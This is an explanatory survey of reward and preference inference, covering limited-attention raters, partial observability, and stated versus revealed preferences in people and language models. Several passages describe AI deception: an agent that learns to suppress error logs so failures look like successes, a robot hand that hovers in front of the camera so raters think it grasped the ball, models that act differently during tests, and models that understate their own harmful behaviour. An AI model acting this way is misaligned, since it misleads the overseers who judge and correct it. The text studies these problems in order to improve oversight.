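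Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific planning errors, such as looking only a few steps ahead. This method requires researchers to specify the possible errors in advance. Researchers later started with a flexible planner that was close to noisily rational and adjusted it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Starting near rationality favours explanations in which the agent mostly gets what it wants, which is itself a normative assumption.

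Another approach is to learn how people choose actions from tasks with a known goal, as Hong and colleagues did with Lunar Lander. An investigator who has seen players misjudge gravity in those tasks will not take their later crashes as evidence that they want to crash. The method assumes that people make the same mistakes when the investigator doesn't know their goal.

An investigator can sometimes test for a planning error by removing the need to plan. Someone who takes a small nearby reward instead of a large distant one may not have looked far enough ahead, or may dislike waiting. The investigator can tell them where each route leads, without moving either reward. If they switch to the distant reward, they had probably failed to plan for it. Moving the large reward closer wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because it shortens both the plan and the wait.

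Evidence from inside the agent can help when behaviour can't. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens. She can call his bet or fold. She calls, and there are two explanations:

- She wants money. She estimates from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand, so she expects to win.
- She wants to flatter Bob by letting him win. She infers from his confidence that he has the tens, so she expects to lose.

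The rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead Alice to call. If she were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low. But this works only if the program's variables represent what their names suggest, and a brain has no labelled variables.

Examining an agent's internals is more important if the agent behaves differently during tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind inverse reinforcement learning then fail, so a limited set of tests may not identify an AI system's objectives.

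### Close in value or hard to see

Some errors are specific enough to model. Xing studies choosers with limited attention, and assumes that for each comparison

log-odds = default + attention × difference in deliberative reward

Deliberative reward, as before, is what the chooser would favour on reflection. The default is a tendency to pick one option regardless of its deliberative reward, perhaps because it comes first or has a familiar layout. Attention works like the inverse temperature but can vary between comparisons.

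The formula is based on a theory of rational inattention. Suppose a chooser pays a cost κ for each unit of information and picks options to maximise the average payoff minus this cost. Given the facts of the case, the best strategy picks each option with a probability proportional to

(how often the chooser picks it overall) × exp(payoff/κ)

Taking the logarithm of the ratio for two options gives Xing's formula, where the attention is 1/κ and the default is the log-odds that the chooser picks one option over the other before looking at the facts. Xing uses this result only as motivation, since real defaults also reflect things like the order of the answers.

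Readers may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one contains an invented reference that hardly anyone checks, although almost everyone would reject that answer if they knew about it. The Bradley–Terry model infers equal rewards in both cases. Xing points out that the hidden differences are often the ones that matter most for safety, because an AI system's subtle mistakes are the hardest to notice.

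Comparisons alone can't separate the three terms because each choice rate gives one number and the formula has three unknowns. A reader who picks A over B 62% of the time has log-odds of 0.5, which fit all of these explanations:

| Default | Attention | A's reward minus B's | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | A is slightly better, and the reader notices |
| 0 | 0.1 | 5 | A is much better, but the reader barely notices |
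| 0.5 | 0 | Anything | The reader goes by layout alone |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | B is better, but A's layout outweighs this |

Collecting more pairs doesn't solve the problem, because each new pair can have its own default and level of attention. For any rewards and any levels of attention, we can set each default to whatever makes the formula match the observed choices. If we assume there are no defaults, the majority choice in each pair shows which option has the higher deliberative reward, but not by how much. Even then, fitting a single Bradley–Terry reward can reverse the order, as in Xing's earlier example.

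Defaults can also pass the loop test. Suppose answers A, B and C have deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the reader's attention is 0.5 for every pair, and C is more polished, which adds 2 to its log-odds against A or B. The choices then fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 2, so every loop sums to zero even though C, the worst answer, ranks first.

### How many inattentive answers it takes

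Even if the investigator knows the reader's attention and there is no default, low attention makes answers much less informative. Suppose A's deliberative reward is either δ higher than B's or δ lower, and the investigator wants to find out which from n answers, with a chance of error of at most α in either case. Writing β for attention, Xing proves that this requires

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)²/(β²δ²)

The proof measures how much the distribution of answers differs between the two cases. The reader picks A with probability σ(βδ) if A is better and σ(−βδ) if it is worse. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions is βδ tanh(βδ/2), which is at most (βδ)²/2. With n independent answers, the divergence is n times as large. By Pinsker's inequality, a test can achieve the required accuracy only if the total divergence is at least 2(1 − 2α)², and rearranging this gives the bound.

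For a 5% chance of error and a reward difference of 0.5, the investigator needs at least 13 answers if attention is 1 and at least 1,296 if it is 0.1. Going with the majority would take about 43 answers in the first case and 4,300 in the second. Because the minimum grows with the inverse square of attention, it may well be cheaper to pay one rater to check an answer properly than to collect a hundred hurried opinions. If the investigator doesn't know whether there is a default, no number of answers is enough.

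Investigators can therefore learn more by changing the conditions. If they highlight the suspicious reference, or give raters more time and the means to check it, the choice rate should shift if raters had missed a difference that matters to them, and stay close to even if they value the two answers almost equally. This assumes that highlighting makes the flaw easier to see without making it seem more important than it is. Showing the answers in both orders can correct for a default to whichever comes first. If coming first adds the same amount to either answer's log-odds of being chosen, averaging A's log-odds over the two orders cancels that amount. Averaging doesn't remove a default to the more polished answer, because the same answer is more polished in both orders.

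To measure attention itself, the investigator needs comparisons whose true differences are known. Xing analyses an experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between two tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the size of each difference. A given difference had six times as large an effect on the log-odds of choosing the closer bar for the most sensitive person as for the least sensitive. Some of this variation may reflect eyesight or effort rather than attention, but it would need correcting whatever the cause.

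The experiment also recorded where people looked and how long they took to respond. For the same difference in angle, each extra second spent looking at one bar went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, although people may look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences, so they gave information about the size of the difference that single choices almost entirely lacked. Xing suggests using response times to tell near-ties from large differences that raters fail to resolve. That may work when raters sense a difference, but a rater who doesn't notice the invented reference has no reason to answer faster or slower than for a real tie.

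How much limited attention explains in practice is uncertain. Xing expected the excess of cycles to be largest where answers are hard to evaluate, and in the Chatbot Arena votes it was largest for coding prompts. But there was no excess for mathematical prompts, whose answers are surely not much easier to evaluate, and there were too few votes to test either kind of prompt firmly.

### Judging what seems to have happened

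A fully attentive chooser can still be wrong about the facts. In an early experiment by Amodei and colleagues, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the ball and the camera, and people approved because they thought it had grasped it. Their approval was evidence that they valued grasping, but training on that approval rewarded the hand for hovering.

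Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a chooser who sees only part of what happened. After seeing an observation o, such as a video or a log file, the chooser assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced it. The value of the observation is the average return under those probabilities, where the return G is the total reward of a course of events. The choice rule is logistic:

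P(o over o′) = σ(β(E[G | o] − E[G | o′]))

Here β is again the inverse temperature, and E[G | o] is the average return the chooser expects after seeing o. A developer who overlooks the fact that the chooser sees only o will fit a reward for how good things look to the chooser rather than how good they are.

In one example, an AI agent installs software and the chooser reads the log. The agent can install normally, install while suppressing error messages, or skip the installation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all attempts succeed and that a success is worth 5, a failure with a visible error −3, a failure with a hidden error −4, and skipping 0. Suppose also that when the log shows neither a success nor an error, the chooser thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped. The chooser therefore values a hidden failure at −0.4 instead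 of −4.

| Behaviour | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.4 |

Training on this chooser's answers would teach the agent to hide errors, although the chooser would be better off with a normal installation. If the chooser suspected a hidden failure more than 75% of the time, hiding errors would look worse than a normal installation, and the agent would have no incentive to hide them.

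A chooser who is too suspicious can also teach the agent to produce logs the chooser doesn't want. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 and doing nothing is worth 0. Success normally leaves no message, so when the chooser sees none, it thinks the two equally likely and values the result at 2.5. If the agent proves its success with a long log, and reading the log reduces the value to the chooser by 1, the chooser values the result at 4, so the agent learns to produce the log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They call the opposite problem deceptive inflation, where the agent looks better by making the chooser overestimate the results more. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

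They prove that at least one of these problems must arise whenever training on appearances produces worse behaviour than the best available, provided that each course of events always produces the same observation. (The theorem also requires the truly best behaviour not to tie for best in appearance.) The proof is short. By definition,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

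The trained behaviour has a higher apparent value than the truly best behaviour, but a lower true value. So either its average overestimate must be larger, which is called deceptive inflation, or its average underestimate must be smaller, which is called overjustification.

### When the investigator knows the chooser's beliefs

Lang and colleagues show that an investigator who knows exactly what the chooser believes after each observation can sometimes correct for those beliefs. The choices determine the average return that the chooser expects after each observation, up to an added constant. Two sets of returns are therefore indistinguishable if they give the same averages under all of the chooser's beliefs.

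In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose that, on seeing a success, the chooser thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent installed normally, and that the choices show an average value of 5 for a success. Both kinds of success may be worth 5, but the choices also fit a value of 0 for normal success and 50 for success with errors suppressed, because 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5. An agent trained on the second set of values would suppress errors, even though the investigator was right about the chooser's beliefs.

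In the example with the long logs, by contrast, no ambiguity remains. The chooser's beliefs alone would leave some returns undetermined, but the return must also be a sum of rewards for the situations the agent passes through, and only one set of returns satisfies both conditions. Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated choosers in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary training did not find the best behaviour in any of them, while training that accounted for the chooser's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because under their theory the choices did not determine the answer.

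Lang and colleagues prove that, when no ambiguity remains, a sufficiently small error in the beliefs we assume the chooser has causes only a small error in the inferred returns. But the guarantee weakens as the beliefs come closer to leaving an ambiguity, and nobody could write down a person's probabilities for every possible history of a complicated computer system.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the approach more realistic by describing the chooser's beliefs about features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. The chooser has a reward for each feature and adds these up, weighted by how strongly each feature seems to be present. If the investigator knows that the chooser thought the robot had grasped the ball, the chooser's approval is evidence that they value grasping.

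To infer the reward for a feature, the investigator has to vary what the chooser believes about it. If raters can't run code and therefore give every program the same chance of working, their choices may show how much they value neat formatting, but not how much they value working code. Showing them test results for some programs would change their beliefs and reveal that value too. Lang and Forré prove a general version of this for choosers who can score each observation directly. If every possible combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that the chooser believes in after some observation, the scores determine the value of everything that could happen.

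The investigator may not even know which features the chooser uses. Lang and Forré prove that the investigator can use a richer list of features if a linear formula can convert it into the chooser's own features, both for what happened and for what the chooser believes happened. They suggest obtaining such a list from the internal representations of a large AI model, but this is still a proposal. The investigator would need more varied observations to determine a reward for every feature on a longer list, and the AI model would have to represent what the chooser mistakenly believes as well as what is true.

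A simpler remedy is to let choosers see more. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgments of partial observations, which take little effort, with a few judgments of full ones, which take more, or letting people question the AI system about what it did. Showing people the same cases with both partial and full observations would give a direct estimate of the error from limited observation, assuming they can understand the full record.

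### When the investigator has to guess

The investigator may also lack information. A chatbot developer can see what a user typed, but not what the user intended. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study an investigator who estimates such hidden facts with an imperfect model, then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to the estimates. They prove an upper bound on the error in the reward. Part of this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. Other parts depend on the error in the estimated hidden facts, and more comparisons do not reduce them.

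If the error in the estimates is ε, those other parts are roughly proportional to √ε when ε is small. The statistical part falls to a similar size once N is around 1/ε, up to constants that depend on the problem. Beyond that point, improving the model of the hidden facts is more useful than collecting more preferences. Zolnouri and Cayci tested the result only on artificial data, and their proof requires the influence of the system's past to fade fairly quickly. They also assume that the preferences are based on the correct beliefs given what was observed, so their method addresses only the investigator's mistakes, not the chooser's.

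### Goals and expectations

People can see everything in a clip and still have false beliefs about what will happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and gets a reward of −1 for each step. In one clip, the robot takes one step to the left edge of a grid. In another, it takes two steps towards the treasure on the right. Most people would prefer the second clip, but someone who believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right would prefer the first.

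Suppose this person judges by regret and the investigator knows that the grid doesn't wrap around. If the investigator assumes that the person knows this too, they will conclude that the person wants the robot at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy propose a different quantity, the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end)

V(end) is the future reward the person expects from the situation at the end of the clip. Unlike the V* in the formula for regret, it can be wrong. The investigator infers both V(end) and the reward from the choices, then uses only the reward to guide the robot.

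We can separate the two because V depends only on where a clip ends. If two clips end at the left edge, V is the same for both and cancels. Someone who wants to save steps will then usually prefer the shorter clip, whatever they believe about the edge. Comparing clips with different endings then reveals their expectations. Marklund and Van Roy prove that a full set of such comparisons identifies a reward that ranks all long-run outcomes correctly, even if the person's expectations are false. One condition is that the person thinks the events in a clip have no permanent effect on the future.

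In a test of the method, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed that the robot could pass through the walls and the other did not, so they made different choices. The method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the goal was worth 1 and everything else 0. Using only clips that ended in the same place made learning faster, especially when expectations strongly influenced the choices.

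However, the two clips in a pair must not always start from the same position. Suppose someone prefers chess clips in which the opponent loses their queen. They may enjoy capturing queens, or they may care only about winning and expect the capture to help. If both clips in every pair start from the same position, we can raise the reward for capturing and lower the value expected afterwards by the same amount, or do the reverse, without changing any choice, which is potential shaping again. To tell the two motives apart, we could show two clips that end in the same position, one in which the queen is captured and one in which it was already missing at the start. Someone who cares only about winning should be indifferent between them.

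The method depends on people judging by the bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people judge by regret and have false beliefs about the environment, assuming partial return, regret or bootstrapped return can each lead to inferring the wrong goal. They also assume that a person's expectations stay fixed while watching, but someone who sees the robot bump into the left wall will probably stop believing it can pass through.

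## Comparing stated preferences with actual choices

A rater who marks chatbot answer A as better than answer B is usually only stating a preference. The rater earns the same fee whichever answer they pick and never has to rely on it. A reward fitted to such labels therefore directly explains what people say, but may not predict what they do. An investigator can check whether it does without settling the philosophical dispute over revealed preference.

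### When a label is less informative than a choice, and when it is more

A rater's label is less informative than a user's actual choice when the choice has a downside that the rater doesn't face. Suppose answer A is thorough and takes ten minutes to read, while answer B covers the main point in one. A paid rater may sincerely call A better, but a user in a hurry would pick B. Raters also have little reason to check a reference that somebody else will cite.

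Real choices can also be misleading evidence. Someone may return every evening to a chatbot that flatters them while believing, on reflection, that a franker one would do them more good. Habit can keep people with the first chatbot they tried, and a student who uses a free chatbot may be unable to afford the one they prefer. In these cases the label is probably closer to the deliberative reward, because temptation, habit and price don't affect the rater's judgment of the answers. A company should therefore trust choices when forecasting how many people will use its chatbot, but it has better reason to trust labels when it wants to know which answers people would endorse.

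### How large the gap is in people

Economists have mostly measured the gap between stated preferences and actual choices by comparing what people say they would pay for a product with what they pay when they have to. To get honest figures for real payments, they often ask each person to name a maximum price and then draw a price at random. Anyone whose maximum is at least as high as the drawn price must buy at the drawn price. Someone who values a mug at $10 gains nothing by naming $12, because the higher figure matters only if the drawn price is between $10 and $12, and they would then pay more than the mug is worth to them. If they name $8, they could miss the chance to buy it for $9.

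Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found that hypothetical willingness to pay exceeded real willingness to pay by 21% on average. The gap was larger for expensive products, which they had predicted because a budget limits only real payments. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* analyzed 462 observations from 87 studies and found a much larger overstatement, by a factor of two. It covers contingent valuation, a survey method that economists often use for public goods such as a cleaner river, which people aren't used to buying. The 21% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary products.

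Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people overstate what they would pay by about 10 percentage points more when researchers infer the price from hypothetical choices than when they ask for it outright. This is directly relevant to latent-reward models. To infer the price, marketing researchers often show people several products with different features and prices, fit a utility to their choices, and work out the highest price at which people would still choose the product over buying nothing. Many researchers expected this method to be more accurate because it resembles shopping, but presenting a question as a choice evidently doesn't make people answer as if they had to pay.

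If people overstated every value by 21%, the fitted rewards would all be 1.21 times their true size, but their order and ratios would be correct. The error would matter when people chose between buying a product and keeping their money. Someone who would pay at most $10 would say $12.10, and so would accept a price of $11 in a survey but refuse it in a shop. The percentage gap also grows with the product's value, so the ratios may also be wrong. This doesn't show that raters who compare two free answers get the order wrong, but it is a reason for caution about Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to ask them what they would pay for the better one.

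*Understanding hypothetical bias*, a meta-analysis of 131 studies, examined several ways to narrow the gap between stated preferences and actual choices. Stressing to participants that their honest answers mattered reduced the gap by 95%, and asking them how certain they were reduced it by 99%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because researchers typically count an uncertain "yes" as a "no". A strict enough cut-off can remove any excess of yeses, but it can also discard yeses from people who would have paid.

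A more direct remedy is to let the person make all the choices, then draw one at random and make it binding, so that each choice might count. Developers could do the same with raters, for example by drawing one comparison at random and having raters use the chatbot they picked in it for a real task of their own.

### Stated principles and concrete cases in language models

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) ran a similar comparison on language models. They gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 23 general questions, with ten rewordings of each, and 124 concrete cases. The subjects included morality, risk, fairness and reciprocity. For each question, they found the principle that a model favoured in general and measured how much that principle's share of the answers changed in the concrete cases. The average change was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for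 Gemini. They left Claude out of this comparison because it answered 84% of the general questions neutrally.

Some of these deviations are compatible with a single reward. GPT-4.1 accepted the general principle that one may sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal to swerve into two people as a deviation. But suppose the death of each pedestrian counts as −1, and the death of each person in the car's new path counts as −3 because the car was steered at them. Staying on course then totals −5, swerving into one person −3, and swerving into two −6, so one reward fits all three answers.

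Other comparisons don't test the model's own preference. For example, one general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, not what the model would choose. In the concrete cases, GPT-4.1 picked the more attractive partner when playing "Peter" and the richer one when playing "Kate", which may well reveal a stereotype.

Chance also contributes to the averages, because each question had only about five concrete cases. A model that favoured the same principle with 80% probability on every prompt would still show an average change of roughly 17 points, so the true effect of context is probably smaller than the averages.

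In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that even the concrete cases were hypothetical. In their study, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a short task and one twice as long, such as sorting 20 words or 40. For the same amount of output, they generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another, models chose which of two questions to answer, and tended to avoid those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The average effect was 310 Elo points, which means models would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time.

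It is unclear what a language model gives up by doing a task, since it has no money or free time to lose. But requiring the model to do the task it chooses ties the choice to behaviour, which users and developers usually want to predict. A useful extension would be to give the same models the same pairs of tasks with and without this requirement, to see whether their choices change.

Models can also describe their own trade-offs inaccurately. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models choose whether to declare a patient ill, declare them healthy or refer them to someone else. They separately asked each model for the probability of illness and the relative penalties it assigned to a missed illness, a false alarm and a referral. Suppose the penalties are 5 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a referral, and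 the patient has a 20% chance of being ill. The average penalty is 0.8 for declaring the patient ill, 1 for declaring them healthy and 0.5 for referring them, so a model with these penalties should refer.

The researchers tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems. The costs that the models reported matched between 24% and 60% of their decisions, while costs fitted to the decisions matched between 61% and 82%. The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to explain those same decisions. Even so, a 24% match with three options is worse than the 33% expected from random guessing.

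Self-reports match choices better when the options are everyday tasks. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. When the models rated the tasks twice, the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.88. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks and carried out the ones they chose. When a model picked the same task both times it was given a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average, but when it switched, the ratings did not differ significantly.

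### Asking for the same value in different ways

A model's answers can also disagree when no principle or moral dilemma is involved. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models short descriptions of a person's preferences and asked for judgments in dollars about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They used 43 items and 300 questions, and asked each question 15 times.

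Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others described two offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Answers to the two kinds of question should agree. If the person would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $500 for one that costs $350, the first leaves a surplus of $100 and the second a surplus of $150. The person should therefore say that the second flight's price would have to rise by $50 to make them indifferent.

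Ford and colleagues gave each item the dollar value that best fit the answers, then measured the remaining error. They also compared the two kinds of question directly for 48 pairs of offers.

| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Pairs with a significant mismatch | Pairs with opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
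| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

The errors are percentages of the average listed price. Chance alone would produce only about two or three significant mismatches per model, so the inconsistency is real, but it is small for flights and apartments and seldom reverses a preference. Qwen had the largest error for hotels but the fewest significant mismatches, probably because its answers varied so much between calls that mismatches were harder to detect. A low number of mismatches is therefore weak evidence of consistency when a model's answers are very noisy.

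These models were estimating what somebody else would pay, so the results are a warning to developers who use a model as a stand-in for a user, but only indirect evidence about any reward of the model's own. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at every price, which someone on a tight budget might reasonably deny.

The values a model appears to hold can also depend on the length of its answers. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested small models from five families on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. They inferred each model's values from one-word decisions and from longer answers in which the model had to put the arguments it valued most first. The two sets of values were only weakly correlated. On 63 opinion questions, they also compared longer answers with each other and found that a model's apparent values changed with the number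 of arguments it had to give. Training the models to follow human preferences improved consistency only modestly. But a one-word decision and the order of a list may measure different things, and some of the models' long answers agreed poorly even with other long answers to the same question.

### Two rewards, one reward or none

A gap between an agent's stated preferences and its choices has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have two rewards, one governing what it says and another governing what it does. It may have a single reward that its statements and choices both reflect with some noise. Or it may have no stable reward, so that its answers depend on how the questions are worded.

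The noise explanation makes a numerical prediction. Suppose each format gives every option a score equal to its reward plus independent noise. Call the variance of the rewards V, and let the reliability of a format be the correlation between two separate runs of it. The scores in a format with reliability k then have variance V/k, while the covariance between formats is V, because the noise terms are independent. Hence

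correlation between formats = V/√((V/k₁)(V/k₂)) = √(k₁k₂)

If statements have a reliability of 0.8 and choices 0.5, a single reward would produce a correlation of 0.63 between them. An observed correlation of 0.6 would not be evidence of a second reward, but 0.2 would be hard to explain by noise alone.

| Explanation | Repeating one format | Comparing two formats | Changing an option |
|---|---|---|---|
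| Two rewards | Answers mostly agree | The same disagreements recur in new wordings | One format can respond without the other |
| One reward, two noisy channels | Answers vary most for close options | Agreement is as good as the noise allows | Both formats respond in the same direction |
| No stable reward | Answers may agree until the wording changes | Disagreements follow no lasting pattern | Irrelevant details matter as much as relevant ones |

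Suppose a person says they want salad but eats chips. If their statements predict what they order for next week, and their past meals predict what they eat tonight, it is useful to describe them as having two rewards. If their statements predict none of their choices, the statements may only show what the person thinks sounds good. A constant bias in reporting can also look like a second reward. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models understated their own harmful behaviour, but most of the understatement disappeared when researchers asked them about AI assistants in general.

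The results of Nahum and colleagues fit a single reward plus noise fairly well, because the models switched between tasks mainly when the tasks' ratings were close. Telling a model that a task was futile also lowered the task's rating and made the model avoid it. However, both the ratings and the choices might reflect general knowledge about which tasks are appealing. *Strangers to Themselves* gives this some support. Direct self-reports correlated with behaviour at only 0.04, and asking a model to compare two situations raised the correlation to 0.22, but questions about AI assistants in general reached 0.16.

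For abstract values, many models may have no settled ranking. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and compared the rankings with the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Letting models answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions raised the correlation for one large Llama model from about 0.2 to 0.7. We would expect this if noise had lowered the original correlation, since the new options remove the closest comparisons. But when models could also answer this way in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. "It depends" can be a sensible answer, as it would be if someone asked Thoma whether she prefers coffee or tea, but it means that looking for a single number for how much a model values privacy is a mistake.

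Yamin and colleagues also found that a model made more diagnoses and fewer referrals when the prompt included its own earlier estimate of the probability of illness, even though this added no medical information. Either the model's internal reward depends on the prompt's wording, or the model had not fully used its estimate until the prompt supplied it. The second explanation is plausible, because its decisions also became more consistent.

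How well stated preferences match choices may therefore differ between subjects and between models. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes work by Ren and colleagues in which self-reports and several kinds of choice agreed better in more capable models. Many of the studies above used small or outdated models, so they may overstate the mismatch in current ones.

### A procedure for checking an inferred reward

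An investigator can test for these problems in five steps, preferably using the same options throughout.

1. **Repeat the question.** This measures reliability, which limits how well any two formats can agree. A language model set to give its most probable answer will repeat itself almost every time, so the investigator should allow random sampling or compare the probabilities of the answers.
2. **Reverse the order.** In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, several models had a position bias of at least 200 Elo points, enough to pick one position about 76% of the time between equally good options. Fitting the bias as a separate term keeps it out of the rewards.
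3. **Reword it.** The new wording should leave the outcomes unchanged. Gu and colleagues' materials include a good example, in which "100 individuals are saved" out of 300 becomes "200 individuals die". A change of preference between these is much harder to reconcile with one reward than a change when the number of victims rises.
4. **Change the response format.** The investigator can ask for a choice, a rating and a price, and allow "no preference" in at least one version. The correlations between formats should then come close to the limit set by their reliabilities.
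5. **Predict new choices that have consequences.** The investigator should fit the reward to some answers and use it to predict different choices that the agent has to act on.

The last and most demanding step is to compare an agent's stated preferences with what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that utilities fitted to seven models' stated choices predicted 94% of their other stated choices, but that using those preferences as incentives had no reliable effect on how well the models performed. Predicting more stated choices is therefore not enough to show that the preferences affect a model's behavior.

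The choices should also be simple enough that planning errors don't affect the comparison. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers, then compares the resulting predictions with what the models do in the final round of economic games, when there are no later moves to plan for. Even in that round, the models' behavior differed from the predictions, most consistently in how much money they earned for themselves.

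Finally, the prediction needs a baseline, which can come from a reward fitted to another model. Wang and colleagues found that different models ranked types of question similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.79, so this baseline may predict the choices just as well. If it does, the investigator has probably learned what language models tend to choose, and little about this one.

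## Looking for the inferred reward inside a language model

To show that an inferred reward causes choices, researchers have to find and change whatever tracks it inside the chooser, which is hard with people. Brain scanners combine the activity of many cells, and researchers can't rerun a person from the same starting state. They also would not repeat Berridge's dopamine experiments on human raters.

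Looking for an inferred reward inside a language model is much easier with access to the model's parameters. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. Researchers can record these numbers, then run the same prompt again with some of them changed and everything else held constant.

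### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Much of this research builds on a method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied to 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then showed each model two at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

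They fitted a random utility model in which each outcome has its own average utility μ and its own variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time. Raising x's variance to 3.5 lowers this to 69%. Separate variances make this rule more flexible than Bradley–Terry, because the log-odds around a loop no longer have to sum to zero, but it still can't produce a cycle of majorities.

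Larger models were more coherent. The fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices more accurately, and the probability that three random outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% if a coin flip decided each comparison. Some of this improvement may come from steadier answers rather than a better-ordered ranking. The reader with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 produces a cycle about 13% of the time, and doubling the reader's inverse temperature reduces this to about 3% without changing the ranking.

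Wang and colleagues found the same trend in 20 mostly newer models that had to carry out the tasks they chose, so the trend is not limited to hypothetical outcomes. Coherence may still depend on the subject. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* describes work by Mikaelson and colleagues in which models had graded but often inconsistent preferences about outcomes that specifically concern AI.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

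Mazeika and colleagues' most striking claim was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this exchange rate from fitted utilities. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U(N) = a ln N + b

They then worked out how many people from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. If two countries have the same slope a and their values of b differ by g, the exchange rate is e^(g/a). A gap of 0.35 gives a rate of about 2 to 1 if a is 0.5, but about 10 to 1 if a is 0.15. A slight preference between nationalities can therefore look extreme if the model's utility depends only weakly on the number of people.

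Critics also objected to the wording of the question. A model asked which state of the world it prefers may compare two pieces of news rather than decide whom to save. One critic reran the experiment with prompts stating that the people in the option it didn't choose would die, and GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues had found that utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different labels and several rewordings. But a correlation across very different outcomes depends mostly on large gaps in utility, such as the one between an asteroid impact and a free kayak, so it can stay high even if the small gaps that determine the exchange rates change a lot.

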